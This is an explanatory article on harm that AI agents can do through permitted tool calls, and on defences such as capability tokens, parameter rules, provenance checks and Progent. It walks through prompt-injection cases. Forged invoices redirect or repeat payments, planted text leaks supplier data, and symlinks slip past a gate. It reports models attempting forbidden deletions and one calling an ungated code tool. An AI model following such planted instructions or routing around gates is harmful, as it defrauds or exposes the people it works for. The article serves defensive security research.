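# Misuse of permitted actions by AI agents: what limits on action type leave open, and which further controls address it

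## How a permitted action can still do harm

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software to complete a task. Companies that deploy agents often limit each one to a short list of operations. An agent for paying bills, for example, can send payments and emails but cannot delete files or change the payroll. Misuse of permitted actions is harm done through the operations on that list, so it can happen even when the limit works as intended. The bill-paying agent could make a permitted payment from an account it is allowed to use and send the money to a thief. Programmers faced the same problem on shared computers in the 1970s. It matters more with agents because an agent reads text from strangers and then fills in the details of each operation itself.

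### Agents, tool calls and limits on them

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it emits a tool call, which is a request to run a named operation with stated parameters, such as "send payment" with a recipient, an amount and a reference. The software around the model runs the operation and returns the result, and the model then picks its next step. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide from an open-source security community, lists planning, memory and tool use as typical features of an agent.

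A tool call's action type is the kind of operation it performs. A payment of $5 to a stationer and a payment of $50,000 to a stranger have the same action type, and most of the trouble arises because one type can cover such different actions. An action-type bound lets an agent perform only listed action types on listed resources. Builders enforce it with a gate, which is software outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call before it runs. They often express the permission as a capability. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, whose vocabulary the field still uses, defines a capability as "an unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder's right to access the object it names. For agents, the ticket is often a digitally signed token for a stated action type on a stated resource.

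Builders put the limit outside the model because they cannot rely on the model's judgement once it reads untrusted text. A model receives its owner's instructions and the documents it is working on as one stream of text, so it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by planting text in material the agent reads, and the agent follows it. Developers train models to resist such text and filter what comes in, but these defences remain probabilistic, as Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao argue in *AgentCap* (2026). They also operate inside the reasoning process that the attacker is trying to steer.

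*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a sandbox test of 27 models in which planted text presented a forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's task. The 12 cheaper models, of the kind a company might pick for high-volume work, attempted the forbidden call in 60% of cases on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19%. Rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 100%. The exact rates deserve little weight, because they count attempts rather than completed thefts, they come from one independent researcher's own benchmark, and the gap between the two groups has no confidence interval. The effect of wording alone does seem informative. One model, mistral-large, went from 3% under a crude injection to 46% under one that fitted the task, so a builder who tests a model against one style of attack learns rather little about how it will respond to another.

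### An accounts-payable agent

Suppose a company runs an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices from an inbox, pays them, and emails each supplier a payment notice. Its limits allow two types of action, calling "send payment" on one bank account and calling "send email". The company's books list 40 suppliers. About 20 invoices arrive each day and average $110, so the agent pays out roughly $2,200 a day. The inbox accepts email from outsiders, as an invoice address generally must.

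An attacker who takes complete control of the model still cannot access the payroll account, because the gate blocks that call regardless of the model's input. But the calls that the gate allows can still do harm in many ways.

The agent can pay the wrong party. An outsider sends an invoice in the name of a real supplier and adds that the supplier has changed banks. The agent calls "send payment" on the correct account, for the expected $110, but enters the outsider's account number. The bound covers only the action type and the paying account, so the list of 40 suppliers in the company's books doesn't stop the payment. The message need not look like an attack on an AI. Criminals have long sent the same letter to human clerks, a fraud known as business email compromise. Mellafe Zuvic tried a subtle version on a mock payment agent with two of the cheaper models, and each attempted the unauthorised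 payment in all ten trials.

A supplier on the list can also be overpaid. A $110.00 invoice could become an $11,000 payment because someone at the supplier inflated it or because the model dropped the decimal point. A check on recipients would not catch the overpayment, since the supplier is genuine. The limit on action type doesn't specify a normal amount, so only the account balance caps the payment.

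An agent can also do harm by paying the right supplier the right amount repeatedly. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) examines how many transfers an agent can make from one authenticated confirmation to transfer $500. The danger arises when the agent cannot tell whether a call succeeded, for instance because the reply timed out, and issues an equivalent call to be safe. Single-use tokens do not necessarily prevent this, because the system may mark one token as used and then issue another for the same confirmation. In the accounts-payable office, 50 payments of $110 to one supplier come to $5,500, more than two days' normal spending, yet no single payment looks odd. Such a breach is a cumulative violation, which can be detected only by considering the pending action together with earlier ones.

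The remaining abuse is a data leak, with no irregular payment. An invoice contains an instruction to include in the payment notice, "for reconciliation", the prices and bank details of the other 39 suppliers. The agent has their invoices in the inbox, and it sends the details in a permitted email to a supplier it would have written to anyway. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes a similar attack on an office assistant. A user asks for a summary of an email thread, and a hidden message in the thread directs the assistant to send out the whole conversation with earlier attachments. He bases it on EchoLeak, a real exploit in which the Copilot assistant leaked data using the victim's own permissions. OWASP's *Agentic AI* notes more generally that restricting each tool does not prevent an agent from chaining tools, using one to fetch sensitive data and another to send it out.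 In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder had already distinguished controlling who gets information from controlling what the recipient does with it. Their example was a tax adviser who must not pass a client's income on to a firm that compiles mailing lists. They found that systems for the second kind of control were rare and incomplete at the time.

Permitted actions can do harm even when nobody is attacking the agent. An agent can overpay or pay twice by mistake. Agents also overreach, which means they go beyond what the user authorised. For example, an agent told to clear the overdue invoices might pay the disputed ones too. A bound's residual risk is all the harm that remains possible while every action stays inside the bound.

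### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy*, the 1988 paper in which Norm Hardy named the underlying problem, describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users of a compiler, a program that translates source code, could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used, and the engineers gave it permission to write in its home directory so that it could save them. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing records.

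The code that wrote the output was correct until the engineers added the new permission. The compiler then held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the engineers who had installed it, and it had no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler cannot refuse files in other directories, because users have good reason to name them. It cannot check for the billing file by name, because that directory holds other sensitive files and will hold more. Meanwhile, the operating system's rule for opening a file had grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each clause that widened the rule created a security problem, and each restriction broke some legitimate program.

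The accounts-payable agent is in the same position as the compiler. The company gives it authority over a bank account, and an outsider without that authority supplies the account number to pay. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao observe that an injection therefore only has to redirect an agent that already holds permission, without defeating a security check. They attribute the weakness to ambient authority, which is permission that attaches to a program's identity and stays available for whatever the program does next, like a bank login that remains valid for a whole session. The compiler's permission to write in its home directory was also ambient.

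### What least privilege and capabilities leave open

The standard advice is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend that every program run "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", primarily to limit the damage from an accident or error. If privileges are counted by action type, the accounts-payable agent already complies, because its job requires both sending payments and sending notices. Every abuse above uses only what the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder note that anyone who knows the combination of a vault can take any of the diamonds in it, and similarly, anyone who may send payments from the account can send any payment. For least privilege to restrict the agent further, a builder has to define privileges more narrowly than "send payment".

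Hardy's remedy was to use capabilities, objects that both identify a file and authorise writing to it. The engineers would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and each user would pass in a capability for the file that should receive the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it to pass in, and the compiler could no longer accidentally use the engineers' authority to carry out a user's request.

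Payments fit this scheme less well. Hardy's user had to hold some right over the output file, but a payee needs no right over anything to receive money. The account number is plain data, which the agent copies from an invoice into a call that it properly makes with the company's capability. A capability determines which authority the agent uses, but not whether the agent uses it wisely. The company could issue a separate capability for each of the 40 suppliers, so that none covered a stranger's account, but overpayments, repeated payments and leaks through the notice would still be possible.

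Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's AgentCap issues capabilities to agents call by call. Its sample banking policy allows a token that covers one payment and expires after 30 seconds, and it requires the agent to declare a purpose from a fixed list, such as paying a bill. But the model supplies the declaration, so an agent deceived by a forged bill can still declare that it is paying a bill. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao conclude that capabilities are not enough when an attacker controls the parameters of a legitimate operation, and they add a check on provenance, the record of where a value such as the recipient came from.

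Many builders start without a check on the values in each call. Mellafe Zuvic distinguishes making a tool available to an agent from authorising a specific call with specific values, and looked for both in the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Agent Toolkit of the payments company Stripe. All three toolkits let a builder restrict which tools or actions an agent can use. By default, none of them checks the recipient or amount against a policy and refuses calls that violate it. Builders can add such a check, and Stripe's servers may apply rules that the public code does not show, so the finding describes the defaults and not what any given company runs.

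### "Tool Misuse and Exploitation"

OWASP (2025) lists this problem as "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" in its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, published on 9 December 2025, and highlighted it in the announcement. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, describes the category as the harmful use of valid tools, often in sequences that remain "in policy" and within the agent's permissions. In his example, a tool accepts plain-language commands to clean out old items. An attacker's input leads the agent to treat current records as old and delete them. The agent then emails the affected data to an outside address, using a tool it is permitted to use.

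Tool misuse overlaps with other categories. Sotiropoulos puts text that turns an agent towards someone else's objectives under "Agent Goal Hijack" and gives a confused deputy as his example of "Identity & Privilege Abuse", so a forged invoice could plausibly count under any of these headings. Tool misuse can also occur without an attacker. The summary in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) lists ambiguous prompts and excessive privilege as causes, alongside poisoned inputs.

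### Four controls to add to the bound

Builders can reduce the risk that remains after limiting an agent's action types in four main ways. They can narrow the parameters of a permitted action, so that "send payment" accepts only the accounts of the 40 listed suppliers. They can limit how much and how fast the agent acts, which caps the loss, although Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao point out that a rate limit does not distinguish legitimate calls from an attacker's calls within the same limit. They can have the system that receives the action, here the bank, check each payment against its own rules and records before carrying it out. They can also require a person to approve or refuse a specific pending payment. Sotiropoulos recommends combining several mitigations, including strict tool scopes, rate limits and approval of individual actions.

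## What a limit on action type guarantees

Advocates of limits on action type assume that an attacker will eventually deceive the model, so they let the model choose only what to attempt. A gate then allows or blocks each attempt according to fixed rules, regardless of the reasons behind it.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre takes this view in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, which advises designers to treat a language model as "inherently confusable" and to focus more on fixed, non-AI safeguards that limit what the system can do. In *Before the Tool Call*, Uchibeke (2026) goes further and calls the gap between what agents can do and what they should do a problem of authorisation, not alignment. Uchibeke's company, APort Technologies, develops software of this kind. In its public contest, attackers got the model to commit a violation 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy,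 and never in 879 attempts under a restrictive one. The zero partly reflects how much the restrictive policy forbade.

*Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) offers a cleaner comparison between telling a model not to use certain tools and removing them. It gave each model 200 tasks with tools from two domains, only one of which the model was allowed to use. When the prompt listed the allowed tools and forbade the rest, Claude Haiku 4.5 still picked a forbidden one in 11.5% of tasks, though the rate may be inflated because the test forced models to pick some tool. When a proxy removed the forbidden tools from the list, the rate was zero for every model. The design guarantees that result because the forbidden tools are no longer there to pick, and advocates favor this kind of limit for that guarantee.

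A gate also works regardless of what caused the bad request. Planted text and a backdoor hidden in a model's weights require very different detection methods, but Mellafe Zuvic points out that both lead to a proposed tool call, which the same rule can refuse.

### From proposal to execution in AgentCap

AgentCap, a system that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao published in November 2026, is one such gate. Suppose the accounts-payable agent has to pay a supplier $110. The model outputs a proposed "send payment" call with its parameters and a declared intent, such as paying a bill. A wrapper around the tools passes this proposal to a policy engine before anything reaches the bank.

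The policy engine then checks seven conditions, all of which must hold:

- the agent is not in quarantine after earlier anomalies
- the operation appears in the policy's catalogue
- the declared intent is on the list for that operation
- the agent's trust score is high enough
- the agent already holds any prerequisite tokens, which for a payment in the sample banking policy means one for checking the balance
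- the new token would not complete a forbidden combination with others from the same session
- protected values, such as the recipient, have an acceptable provenance

If the proposal passes, the engine issues a digitally signed token with thirteen fields. The values below come from the sample banking policy where it specifies them, and the rest are illustrative.

| Field | Value for the $110 payment |
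|---|---|
| Token identifier | A unique number |
| Agent | The accounts-payable agent |
| Action | Write |
| Resource | Transfers from the company's bank account |
| Declared intent | Pay a bill |
| Session | This morning's run |
| Trust score at issue | 0.8 |
| Time of issue | 09:00:00 |
| Expiry | 09:00:30 |
| Call budget | 1 |
| Prerequisites | Balance check |
| Forbidden-combination groups | Financial writes |
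| Audit reference | The log entry for this decision |

The engine checks where the recipient came from before it issues the token, but the token itself authorises an action on a resource and has no field for the recipient or the amount.

The agent then presents the token with its call to a gateway. The gateway verifies the signature and checks that the token has not expired or been revoked, that some budget remains, that the right agent is presenting it, and that the call matches the stated action and resource. It forwards the call to the payment tool and returns the result only if every check passes. Issuing and verifying a token each take less than a tenth of a millisecond at the median, which is fast enough to check every call.

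AgentCap also treats denials as anomalies, which lower an agent's trust score. The score starts at 0.8 by default and falls by 30% with each anomaly, so three in a row bring it to 0.56, 0.39 and 0.27. The agent loses its permission to write after the second and all its permissions after the third. This catches an agent that keeps requesting forbidden calls. An agent that diverts money through permitted payments triggers no denials, and its score rises slightly with each payment that other software doesn't flag as anomalous.

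### Delegation by attenuation

Agents increasingly hand parts of a job to other agents, and a bound would be worth little if an agent could pass on more authority than it had. AgentCap's rule for a delegated token compares five quantities with those of the parent token: the action *a*, the resource *r*, the call budget *b*, the expiry *e* and the remaining depth *d*, which is the number of further times that agents may delegate the authority. With a prime marking the child's values, the rule is:

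a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e, d′ < d

Suppose the accounts-payable agent holds a token for 20 payments that expires at noon, with a remaining depth of 2. It may give a worker agent 5 payments until 11:00 with a depth of 1. The worker may give another agent 5 payments or fewer with a depth of 0, and that agent can't delegate further. Because the depth must fall at every step, every chain ends. The gateway checks each link from the last agent back to the policy engine, including whether anyone has revoked a token. However, the rule only compares a child token with its parent, so without a shared count, an agent with 20 payments could still grant 20 to each of three workers.

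Security engineers call this narrowing attenuation, and AgentCap's version descends from the macaroon, a credential that Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, in *Macaroons* (2014), designed for cloud services. A macaroon resembles a browser cookie, except that whoever holds it can add restrictions, called caveats, and cannot remove them. It relies on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a fixed-length code which nobody can work backwards. The service computes a first code from its own secret key and the macaroon's identifier. Each new caveat then yields a new code, with the previous code as the key:

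code₁ = HMAC(code₀, "payments only")

code₂ = HMAC(code₁, "before noon")

The macaroon contains its caveats in plain text and only the latest code. A holder of code₂ can therefore add a third caveat, but removing "before noon" would require code₁, which the macaroon no longer contains. The service recomputes the chain from its secret key and rejects any macaroon whose caveats don't produce the final code. Birgisson and colleagues credit earlier chained designs going back to the Amoeba operating system. They acknowledge the drawback that only the service holding the key can verify the result. AgentCap uses public-key signatures, so a verifier can authenticate a token without contacting the issuer.

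Attenuation guarantees that authority never grows, but it doesn't determine how much to grant at the start. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026), which uses macaroons for groups of agents, notes that a macaroon cannot infer which privileges a request such as "Salary of Project Phoenix lead?" warrants. It therefore adds a trained text-matching model that selects privileges before any agent starts work. The model retrieved the right set about 90% of the time. In AgentCap, delegation leaves the action and resource unchanged, so a worker agent that receives "send payment" can pay anyone its parent could, but fewer times and for a shorter period.

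*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) proposes a token that can also carry a budget. For example, a traveller gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000, and the coordinator passes $1,500 of it to an agent that reserves flights. The airline can then check for itself that each step only narrowed the grant. The proposal has no experimental results yet, and it leaves each service to define what counts as narrower in its own field.

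### AgentCap's test results

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two collections of simulated office tasks with planted attacks. AgentDojo has 97 benign tasks and 949 attacked instances across banking, travel, the chat program Slack and general office work. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked instances, and they added 51 without attacks. An attack counts as successful if the attacker's action runs, and utility is the share of the user's own tasks that the agent completes.

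| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without and with AgentCap | Utility under attack, without and with | Change in utility on clean tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63%, 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% | −3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23%, 0.00% | 75.68%, 75.04% | −7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24%, 8.63% | 74.10%, 62.24% | −11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95%, 0.00% | 72.96%, 65.37% | −5.9 points |

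They ran each condition once. That matters little for the fall in attack success, which is large and based on about a thousand instances per row. But the four losses on clean tasks in the last column amount to only three, seven, six and three tasks, so a second run could easily change them.

The zeros are evidence for the whole policy, not for a limit on action type alone, because AgentCap relies on its provenance check to refuse a redirected payment. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao froze the policies before the tests, but the tests still favoured the policies because they were written from descriptions of the tasks the agents would perform. Few companies could list their legitimate tasks so completely. The attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o either asked only for a text reply, which does not pass through a gate on tools, or used a parameter or data field that the policy, though correctly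 enforced, did not protect.

Progent, an earlier system, can have a model write new rules for tools and their parameters for each task. On AgentDojo, Progent let more attacks through than AgentCap and completed 68.04% of clean tasks and 59.64% under attack, against 78.35% and 74.88% for AgentCap with GPT-4o. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao attribute the lower completion rates to overly narrow rules that blocked legitimate values the model had not anticipated. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) ran Progent on the banking tasks with a smaller open model, and performance on clean tasks fell from 79.2% to 62.5%. Progent's developers report a drop of only about 3 points. Both of the less favorable results come from developers of rival systems, though they ran Progent's public code and agree on the direction. The size of the drop probably depends a good deal on the model that writes the rules.

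### Attempts and executions

An attack success rate can count the actions a model attempted or only those that were carried out. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) measures the two separately. The paper first appeared in August 2026, and a revision on 20 October withdrew several headline claims and limited the claims about the gate to the checks Leong tested.

In one test, a forged record in the agent's memory told it to delete files. GPT-4.1-mini attempted the forbidden deletion in 99.4% of trials, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 in 100%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 in none. The software that ran the tools required a valid token for any deletion, and no deletion ran without one. Leong stresses that this result follows from the software's design and is not evidence about the models. Newer models may attempt fewer forbidden deletions than these models from 2025, but advocates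 of gates would reply that a company can't rely on that, because attempt rates are unstable even for a single model. Under matched conditions, GPT-4.1 carried out the deletion call in 1 of 126 trials on one of the provider's server configurations and in 16 of 74 on another.

In a second test, Leong ran GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in a sandbox with real files for the gate to protect. In some trials, the software held a token for deletions in one folder, and content planted through a legitimate channel contained instructions to delete files elsewhere. The models made 83 attempts outside the permitted folder, and the gate blocked them all. Of these, 34 went through a symbolic link, a shortcut inside the permitted folder that pointed outside it. A simpler check that only compared the text of the file path with the folder's name would have approved all 34. So even a limit on resources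 depends on identifying which resource a name refers to.

When the planted content contained instructions to delete items inside the permitted folder, the models carried them out in 31 of 42 trials. In a later run that allowed longer model outputs, they did so in 36. The gate worked correctly throughout, since its policy allowed deletions in that folder and could not distinguish those the owner wanted from those an attacker had suggested. For the accounts-payable agent, the 83 refusals correspond to attempts on the payroll, and the 31 deletions to payments from the right account to the wrong person.

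### The guarantee and its assumptions

A limit on action type guarantees that every call that executes is one the policy permits. A pure action-type bound permits every call of a listed type on a listed resource, with any parameters. The guarantee holds for every model and every attack, including attacks not yet invented, and no training method offers anything comparable. It holds only under three assumptions.

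The limit holds only if every call passes the gate. An agent that can also open a web browser might pay through the bank's website without using the "send payment" tool. In Leong's sandbox, Gemini 2.5 Pro three times called a code-execution tool that the gate did not cover. The sandbox returned a dummy result, but a live system might have run the code. Uchibeke likewise assumes that the surrounding software invokes the check before each call.

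The signing keys must stay secret, because anyone who obtains one can issue tokens that the gateway will accept. Subramanian and Sengupta therefore propose keeping the keys in a separate module that never places them in the text the model reads, so that no planted instruction can get the model to reveal them. Stolen tokens are a similar but smaller problem. Giving tokens short lifetimes and checking the agent that presents them reduces the risk.

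The policy also has to permit what the company means to permit, and the gate's code has to apply it correctly. This is probably the assumption that fails most often. Yu and colleagues used a language model to turn written company policies into rules, and found structural defects in 36.7% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13.2% of those for a retailer. For example, a clause requiring the agent to authenticate the user before any action became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. People soon notice an error like that because work stops, but a rule that permits too much can go unnoticed until someone exploits it. AgentCap includes an analyser that looks for conflicting rules and dangerous combinations, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao say it cannot make up for an over-permissive policy.

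Even when all three assumptions hold, the user may not have wanted the call. Yu and colleagues' gate is much stricter than a limit on action type. In the banking tests, it allowed payments only to parties the user had named or the account had paid before, and it refused every payment to the attacker's account. But in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent made the planted payment to a known payee instead, which the policy permitted. With a second model, this happened in 11 of 140 runs.

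A limit on action type also doesn't guarantee that a permitted call is harmless. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), on agents that manage servers, lists "harmful but policy-compliant actions" among the risks that remain after all its layers of protection, and gives the example of a restart that is permitted but wrong. Uchibeke says the system does not defend against actions within the authorised scope that have unintended side effects. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the gap between what an agent can do and what it should do is a matter of authorisation, unless someone can write a policy that anticipates every such effect. Two calls that are harmless separately may also do damage together, as in the leak of suppliers' prices.

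### The most damaging permitted sequence

If an attacker controls the model completely, the company should expect the worst sequence of calls that the gate lets through. The NCSC puts the potential impact of prompt injection at whatever would follow from "giving an attacker direct access" to the tools. In symbols, if *A* is the set of permitted calls and *H* the harm that a sequence of calls does, the worst case is

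W(A) = the maximum of H(a₁, …, aₙ), over every length n and every choice of a₁, …, aₙ from A

An action-type bound restricts *A* but sets no limit on *n*, and it leaves the parameters of each call open.

Suppose the accounts-payable account holds a month's payments, or $48,400 at $2,200 a day for 22 working days. With no limit beyond action type, an attacker could steal all of it in one call or in 440 ordinary-looking payments of $110. Tokens that last 30 seconds and cover one call would not prevent this if the policy engine checked only the action type, because it would issue a new token each time. At AgentCap's median speeds, issuing and verifying 440 tokens would take about 0.065 seconds. If the bank allows a $20,000 overdraft, the worst-case loss would be $68,400 plus any money that arrives before somebody notices the theft.

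The email permission allows further harm that the balance doesn't cap. The agent can send the prices and bank details of all 40 suppliers to any address. It can also email those suppliers, or anyone else, from the company's genuine address, which would make another invoice fraud easier to start.

The limit still helps, because without it the worst case would also include the payroll account and whatever else the agent's credentials could reach. Removing a call from *A* can never increase *W*, but it lowers *W* only if every worst sequence used that call. Taking away the agent's ability to delete files, for example, would be sensible but would leave the $48,400 as exposed as before.

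### Why a declared intent adds little

Several systems try to prevent calls that are permitted but unwanted by recording the purpose of each call. Their effectiveness depends largely on who supplies the purpose, and in AgentCap the model does. AgentCap's sample banking policy accepts two intents for a payment, "pay bill" and "send payment", and the second accurately describes any payment. A longer list of intents would not help much, because an attacker who controls the model can have it declare whichever intent passes. The intent check therefore does not reduce the set of calls that such an attacker can get through.

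*KAIJU* (2026), which describes another gate for agents, compares an intent set by the model to "asking the model to approve its own actions". Mellafe Zuvic raises the same objection to any permission a model writes for itself, since the injection that corrupts the call could also corrupt the permission. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao accept this objection and do not treat the model's declared intent as evidence of good behaviour. They use it to stop a token issued for one purpose from being used for another, and to leave a record for auditors. It may also catch a model that an attacker has only partly deceived.

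Declaring the agent's intent from outside the model can offer more protection. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), whoever starts the session declares the task in advance, including which resources and sequences of actions it may involve and which resources it must not touch. The declaration can only narrow the agent's existing permissions, and the agent cannot change it. At the accounts-payable office, a manager could start each morning's run with a declaration that covers that day's invoices and excludes the disputed ones. The system would then block any payment outside the declaration.

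The declaration then has to match what the person wanted. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) uses a classifier to turn a request into a certificate that can reduce the agent's authority but never add to it. A certificate that is too broad can stay within the agent's standing permissions and still allow more than the user asked for, so the protection depends on how accurately the classifier reads the request. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that every such reading is an estimate and objects to calling it "verified". Someone can check the record of a payment afterwards, but nobody can observe what the user had in mind, and later feedback is influenced by the outcome. Also, if the manager's declaration covers all of that day's invoices, it covers a forged one that arrived the same morning.

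## Narrowing the parameters of a permitted action

Advocates of narrower parameters think most of the risk that remains after limiting action types comes from permissions that are too broad. For example, a company might allow an agent to "send payment" when its job only requires payments of up to $500 to known suppliers. Software can check the narrower permission exactly, without needing a model to judge each payment or a person to approve it.

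*Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, a post by engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, argues for limiting parameters with the example of a retailer's customer service agent. The agent might refund more than the limit, discount products that the retailer excludes from discounts, or look up one customer's data while serving another. Removing tools would not help, because the agent needs the tools for all three tasks, but each error shows up in a parameter. AWS accepts that people should approve critical operations, but argues that relying mainly on approval sacrifices the agent's autonomy and tires the approvers.

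Some experimental evidence supports the claim about coarseness. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) compared their system, which restricts parameters, with a defence that has a model pick the necessary tools in advance and removes the rest. The tool-level defence let more attacks through and completed fewer of the users' tasks, because it could only block a tool entirely or allow every use of it. Progent's developers made the comparison themselves, but the explanation is plausible for any tool that is both necessary and dangerous.

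### Kinds of condition

The simplest conditions concern a value's form. A schema, a machine-readable description of a tool's parameters, can require the amount to be a number and the recipient to be text. A range check can require the amount to be above zero and no more than $500. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* warns that companies often check the values users enter but not those the model generates, because they assume a model can't produce malformed output. Some systems enforce the schema while the model is still writing the call, so a badly formed call never reaches the gate.

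A list of allowed values is stricter. For payments, the list has to include account numbers, not just names, because a forged invoice carries a real supplier's name.

Other conditions relate a parameter to the user's task. If a user asks an agent to email Alice an update, a message to anyone else is suspect. If the user asks for a summary of unread email, the agent has no reason to send anything. No fixed list of recipients covers both cases, so the rule has to change with the task.

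A rule can also compare a parameter with the result of an earlier call. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives a rule that permits a transfer only if a lookup in the same session returned that account number within the past hour. This stops the agent from paying an account number that the model made up. It also stops payments to a thief's account if the lookup tool searches only the company's supplier records, where an outsider's account won't appear. But if the tool searches every account at the bank, a thief can plant instructions for the agent to look up the thief's account first. AWS also warns that whoever calls the gateway supplies the session identifier and can start a new session at any time. Starting a new session gets around rules that count past transfers, but under this rule it only leads to a refusal, because the new session contains no lookup.

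A provenance check tests where a parameter's value came from. In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's AgentCap, the policy's author marks the user's instruction and selected data fields as trusted, and free-form retrieved text as untrusted. During the run, the software records which values came from each source. It refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted material, but a recipient that also appears in a trusted source passes the check. AgentCap can therefore block an account number planted in a document without banning every value that appears in a document.

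A manager who tells the accounts-payable agent to "pay today's invoices" names no recipient, and every account number arrives in an email from outside. If the instruction were the only trusted source, the provenance check would reject every payment. The company would therefore also have to mark the account numbers in its supplier records as trusted. The check would then accept a number that appears in both the invoice and the records, and reject the new number in a letter announcing that a supplier has changed banks. But if a clerk believes the letter and updates the records, the payment passes both the provenance check and the supplier list. Amounts are harder to check, because the correct amount often appears only on the invoice. AgentCap's sample banking policy applies the provenance check only to the recipient.

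### A rule for the accounts-payable agent

A narrower permission for the agent could read as follows:

```
Allow "send payment" only when:
  paying account   = the company's supplier-payments account
  recipient        = one of the 40 account numbers on the supplier list
  amount           = more than $0 and at most $500
  invoice number   = present and not blank
Refuse every other "send payment" call.
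```

This rule stops the first of the four abuses, payment to a stranger, as long as the list is correct. It only limits the second, overpayment. The gate blocks the $11,000 payment but allows $500 for a $110 invoice, so the company could still lose $390.

The rule doesn't stop repeated payments. Each of the 50 payments of $110 satisfies every condition, and all 50 can carry the same invoice number, because the gate only checks that the number is there. It also doesn't stop the leak of suppliers' prices, which goes out through "send email". A second rule restricting payment notices to addresses on the supplier list wouldn't stop that leak either, because the email in the example went to a listed supplier.

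An attacker who controls the model could still empty the $48,400 account, but would now need 97 payments to do it. The limits also make theft harder because the money can only go to 40 companies that the business knows. A thief would have to be one of those companies, work with one or take over its bank account. An honest supplier that receives too much will usually return the excess or credit it against the next bill.

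### Progent's rules for each task

Progent applies parameter limits in software to agents whose tasks vary. A Progent policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool when the call's parameters meet certain conditions. A condition can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list, check a list's length or match a text pattern. The gate checks the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches neither. By default, it returns a message explaining the refusal so that the agent can carry on with the user's task. A rule can instead stop the agent or ask the user what to do.

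Writing such rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so Progent has a model write them. The model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent reads anything from outside. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, and the first policy allows only a search for that email. Alice's email contains a request to post a summary of recent messages to Slack, so the policy has to expand to allow reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy can narrow again to allow posts only to that name. One of the messages the agent then reads contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider.

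The legitimate request for more tools and the planted one both arrive as tool output, and the model that updates the policy may not be able to tell them apart. Progent therefore classifies each proposed change with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. Let *A(P)* be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* is a narrowing if

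A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The solver searches for a call that *P′* allows and *P* refuses. If there is none, Progent applies the change automatically. Otherwise the change is an expansion and needs approval, either from a person or from a predefined rule. Lowering the $500 ceiling to $400 would be a narrowing, but also allowing any recipient would make the change an expansion, since it would permit a $50 payment to a stranger.

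Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. The model that writes the rules may be fooled into proposing "send email", but it cannot add that permission without approval. As a further precaution, Progent first asks the model whether the latest call warrants an update, without showing it what the call returned.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and on ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios and five attack templates. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and the share of user tasks completed changed little on either benchmark. They also varied how Progent handled updates on AgentDojo:

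| Setting on AgentDojo | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% |
| All updates accepted automatically | 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

The main result comes from the setting that accepted every update, which Shi and colleagues chose to represent a careless user, so the solver's guarantee contributed nothing to it. Most of the reduction came from a model reading an honest request and writing narrow rules once, which supports the view that coarse permissions were the problem. But the goals are clear in many AgentDojo requests, and a vaguer request gives the model less information for writing rules. Performance also depended on which model wrote the rules, although attack success stayed below 5% with every model tested.

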